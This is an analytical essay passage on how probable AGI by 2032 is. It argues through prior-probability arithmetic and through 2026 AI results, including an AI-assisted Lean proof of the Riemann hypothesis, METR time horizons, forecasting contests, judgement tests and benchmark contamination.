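Even Davidson's lowest recommended value gives a probability more than twice Bouchard's limit. But Davidson chose his examples by hand, and he defends 1/300 partly because the result "feels roughly right". His method also ignores everything except the number of failures, so someone with good evidence can reasonably end up below its estimate. To reach his limit from 1.9%, Bouchard would need evidence about 19 times more likely if AGI isn't coming by 2032 than if it is. From 0.65%, he would need a factor of about 6.5.

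Those factors aren't outrageous, and the weaknesses Bouchard lists might have justified one of them if there were no evidence on the other side. But anyone who counts deep learning's weaknesses has to count its successes too. Davidson also counted attempts in two other ways, by the amount of research and by the amount of computation, both of which have grown much faster than the number of years. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* gives his central estimate from all three as an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He published it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

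### What a figure below 0.1% requires

At first sight Bouchard doesn't need to be very sure of anything. If each of the five reasons would be enough by itself to prevent AGI by 2032, then AGI requires all five to be wrong. Someone who was 75% sure of each, and thought them independent, would put the chance of that at

0.25^5 ≈ 0.1%

But the reasons aren't independent. If researchers found a way for networks to learn as efficiently as people, the shortage of data and the difficulty of adapting would disappear together. The need for impossible amounts of electricity would probably go with them, and so would most of the trouble with generalisation. Only the problem of video would be left. If Bouchard is 75% sure that it would still prevent AGI, and *e* is the chance that somebody solves the efficiency problem in time, the forecast can't be lower than

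0.25 × *e*

To keep this below 0.1%, *e* has to be below 0.4%. A 5% chance of solving the problem would put the forecast above 1%, before counting the possibility that the argument has a flaw or that AGI doesn't need to learn as efficiently as people do.

Bouchard would therefore have to be at least 99.6% sure that nobody will make learning that efficient by the end of 2032. The post offers no evidence about how long such discoveries take. It treats learning from video as the same kind of open research problem, and Bouchard writes in a footnote that "we have no idea when it will be solved". Bouchard adds that there would be nothing to complain about if people said the same about AGI. That is a reasonable position, but someone who has no idea when a problem will be solved can't be 99.6% sure that it won't be solved in the next seven years.

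## The AI results of 2026 as evidence that deep learning can suffice

It takes evidence just as strong to be certain that deep learning will produce general intelligence as to be certain that it won't. The best evidence so far that it will comes from 2026, when AI systems proved famous theorems, tied with professional forecasters and completed programming tasks that take people several days. These results disprove some theories about what deep learning can't do. But most of the successes came in work where somebody can eventually check the answer, and the same kinds of system did much worse at work that depends on judgement.

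### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how the prime numbers are spread out. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are below a number *x*. The hypothesis implies that, once *x* is above 2,657, the estimate is wrong by less than

√*x* ln(*x*) / 8π

For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate has to be within about 1.1 million of the true number.

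On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with an unreleased Claude model. The proof, written for the proof checker Lean, is 17 million lines long. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says that is probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

Nobody has read the whole Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but volunteers checked it thoroughly within a day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts had already vetted that version. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of them come with proofs that they can't accept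 a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumptions.

It is harder to establish how much of the proof was Claude's work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Alpöge, who came up with the plan to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and found the right place to try them on the real problem. After that, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested, among other things, chaining together about √*X* copies of an operation called a theta lift to handle a sum of length *X*, which Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Alpöge's timeline covers only six weeks, starting with a result that OpenAI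 announced on October 6. A gifted human therefore supplied the direction, and Claude supplied much of the mathematics. One case can't show how far Claude would have got with a weaker guide, or with none.

Other projects involved less human help. In August, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The agents worked for eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the translation shows stamina more than originality. Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is better evidence of originality, since the company reported that a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

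In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. On October 6 it released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem, according to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, then used AI to prove a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Tao notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that their proof followed one of the routes mathematicians had expected, so not every result needed a surprising idea.

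Hardly anyone expected the Riemann proof. In August Claude had improved a bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%, but Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved". A week before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was still 2035. People who are sure what deep learning will or won't do next should explain why their forecasts are better than these.

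The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must be something people can share and understand. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026), also said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This is a serious complaint about what the proof does for mathematics, but it doesn't make the proof wrong. It also doesn't apply to all of AI's mathematics, because Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu used AI heavily to write a readable proof of a related result about fluids.

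### Tasks that take people days

The evaluation group METR measures how long a task AI can complete. It gives the same tasks to skilled people and to models, and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people take. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in

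log₂(2,000/27) × 3.6 ≈ 22 months

or around September 2028. But a trend doesn't explain why it should continue, and these estimates are imprecise because there are few very long tasks. Early in 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, took that result as a sign that a January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year had been much too low. The November figure of 27 hours turned out to be close to the forecast, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

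Succeeding half the time is also less useful than it sounds. If a project consists of ten tasks in a row and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole project succeeds only once in about a thousand attempts. An agent that can tell when it has failed does far better. With up to seven independent tries at each task, it would finish the project with probability

(1 − 0.5⁷)¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

Whether an answer can be checked therefore matters a great deal. METR's main tasks have checkable answers and mostly involve software and AI research. The organization warns in its FAQ, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents do substantially worse when METR scores their work as a whole instead of with an automatic test.

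METR also tried tasks that require more judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who in 2022 had criticised deep learning researchers for overconfidence, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

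### Predicting what happens next

Forecasting is a useful test because nobody can look up the answer. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. Wilson (December 2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap had also been small that spring, but a year earlier it was 20 points.

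This counts against the idea that AI succeeds only at mathematics and programming, since forecasters have to weigh incomplete evidence and can't prove their answers. But forecasting questions have clear outcomes, so developers can test their bots on thousands of questions whose answers are already known. A manager choosing between two strategies may never find out how the rejected one would have turned out.

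### Where AI systems still fail

OpenAI has measured how well its agents do its researchers' work. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the company's research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

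A November post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents stumbled on core software engineering.

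METR measured a time horizon of 27 hours, yet the models OpenAI tested failed at most tasks that take two to four hours. The two didn't test exactly the same models, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the tasks differ. METR has to write instructions that are complete enough for a stranger to follow, whereas a researcher at OpenAI may assume that the agent knows how a large body of code fits together and what colleagues decided last week. The 27-hour figure therefore applies to one kind of task, and doesn't mean that models could take over any job of that length.

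In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested judgement more directly. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reported that newer models did no better than guessing.

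With only 92 pairs, luck can move a guesser's score by 10 percentage points either way, so even the 60% might be luck, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't mean the model prefers bad proposals. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to explain by luck. GPT-6.2 Astra had also scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so a model can be excellent at working out unfamiliar rules and still be poor at judging which research is worth doing.

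### Has AGI already arrived?

Some people think deep learning has already produced general intelligence. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that existing LLMs are generally intelligent. They said that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either. OpenAI's Greg Brockman later claimed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

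Marcus replied that an AGI wouldn't have needed a gifted human to guide it to the Riemann proof, but that standard is too high. Almost nobody could have proved the hypothesis with any amount of guidance, and people still have general intelligence. Sutton's complaint that LLMs stop learning after training is a better objection, since a new employee who fails at a task can usually learn to do it over the following months. Developers can give a model notes and memory files, but nobody has shown that these are as good as a person's ability to learn a job.

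Whether AGI has arrived depends largely on the definition, as the table shows.

| Definition of general intelligence | What the 2026 results suggest |
|---|---|
| A broad range of abilities at about the level of an ordinary person | Arguably met already |
| Outperforming 90% of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every desk job (LEAP) | Not met, since OpenAI's agents fail at about half of the shorter tasks its researchers give them |
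| Learning any skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Met in some simple games if efficiency means the number of moves, but not if it means cost |
| Everything people can do, including physical work | Almost no evidence, because none of these results involved a robot |

If Chen and colleagues are right, deep learning has already produced general intelligence by their definition. A critic who remains certain that it can't must therefore have a more demanding definition in mind, and should state it. Enthusiasts, likewise, can't claim success under Chen and colleagues' definition and then use it to predict that machines will soon do everyone's job.

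De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math* that Buckmaster called OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, could only play chess, so the comparison should make enthusiasts cautious about treating mathematics as evidence of general ability. But companies now use LLMs, often the same model, for mathematics, programming, forecasting and conversation.

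### Could the tests be faulty or contaminated?

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. Landgrebe and Smith emphasize the problems with SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which models fix real bugs in open-source Python programs. Top systems were scoring about 80% when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on the test. Its evaluators had examined 138 problems that a strong model couldn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In some, the grading code rejected correct solutions. The evaluators also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

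Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct answers lower it. The 59.4% figure covers only the problems that OpenAI chose to audit because a model had trouble with them, so the audit showed flaws in at least 16% of all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, whereas comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gap is partly because the new problems are longer and harder. They also describe a study in which researchers hid one of the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions and some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the test.

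Companies can also choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. If a company tests 20 equally good versions, and luck varies each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 19 points too high on average.

This is a good reason to distrust small improvements on public tests, but it hardly affects the strongest results of 2026. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof couldn't have been in the training data. If Williams is right about its length, Claude also couldn't have copied most of it from Lean code that people had written. The model had certainly read the mathematics it built on, including earlier work by Sergei Stepanov that Alpöge describes as the argument's ancestor, but every human mathematician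 also reads the work they build on. The answers to the Metaculus questions couldn't have leaked either, because the events hadn't happened yet.

Even a perfect proof can be a misleading sample of what AI can do, though. A company that attempts a thousand open problems and solves ten will announce the ten. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, said it had been reasonable to ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. Choosing the problem beforehand removes most of this bias, but not the bias from choosing mathematics, where AI is at its best.

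### Does the credit belong to deep learning?

Claude needed Lean, a symbolic program of the kind Marcus favours, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem also relied on a harness, ordinary software that coordinates their work. A critic could credit these results to hybrid systems rather than to deep learning alone.

One way to divide the credit between Lean and Claude is to ask what each could do without the other. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but it doesn't come up with one, and people had used it for years without getting any closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Without Lean, Claude could still have suggested the chain of theta lifts, but it would have had much more trouble finding its own mistakes, and nobody would have trusted a proof that long. Many mathematicians rely on computers, and nearly all rely on paper, but we still credit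 them with their theorems.

On this view, deep learning was the main contributor to these results, which is enough to undermine the claim that it is a dead end. A critic can instead make the weaker claim that deep learning *alone* can't produce general intelligence, but then she has to accept that a trained network with some fairly ordinary software around it might produce it.

The objection is stronger when applied to training. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has produced big gains in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers and reward the right ones. Lean or a set of software tests may therefore help a network learn a skill, as well as being a tool it uses afterwards. Nobody has an equivalent checker for research plans or philosophical arguments, the areas where models did badly in tests by METR and by Baig and colleagues. If deep learning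 needs a reliable checker to reach a high level at anything, it won't lead to general intelligence without some other way of learning good judgement.

People also have to learn judgement without a checker. They learn it from slow and unreliable feedback, such as seeing which of their projects worked out, and networks might do the same. The Metaculus results are mildly encouraging because the bots caught up with professionals at a task where feedback can take months, although each forecasting question does eventually get a definite answer.

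### How far the results should move a credence

The table compares three theories about deep learning. The first is that it can lead to general intelligence. The second is that it can master almost anything with checkable answers but will remain poor at everything else. The third is that it can't do original work even where the answers are checkable. The credences and probabilities are invented to show how the 2026 results change the credence in each theory.

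| Theory | Credence before | Chance of the 2026 results if true | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning can lead to general intelligence | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| It masters only what is checkable | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| It can't do original work | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The third theory was the most popular, but it is no longer tenable. Its failure undermines several arguments for ruling out deep learning that depended on something like it, including the claim that networks only imitate and Bouchard's claim that LLMs never have correct new ideas.

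The credence that deep learning can lead to general intelligence has almost doubled, but it is still below a half. Even if the third theory had made the 2026 results impossible, this credence could have risen only to

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30) = 0.40

because the second theory predicted the results equally well. Another ten famous theorems wouldn't change this. To become 99% sure of the first theory over the second, an enthusiast would need evidence about 150 times more likely under the first, and it would have to come from tasks that nobody can easily check. So far that evidence is thin and mixed. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score, while the newest models in the TASTE test still chose between research proposals about as well as a coin would.
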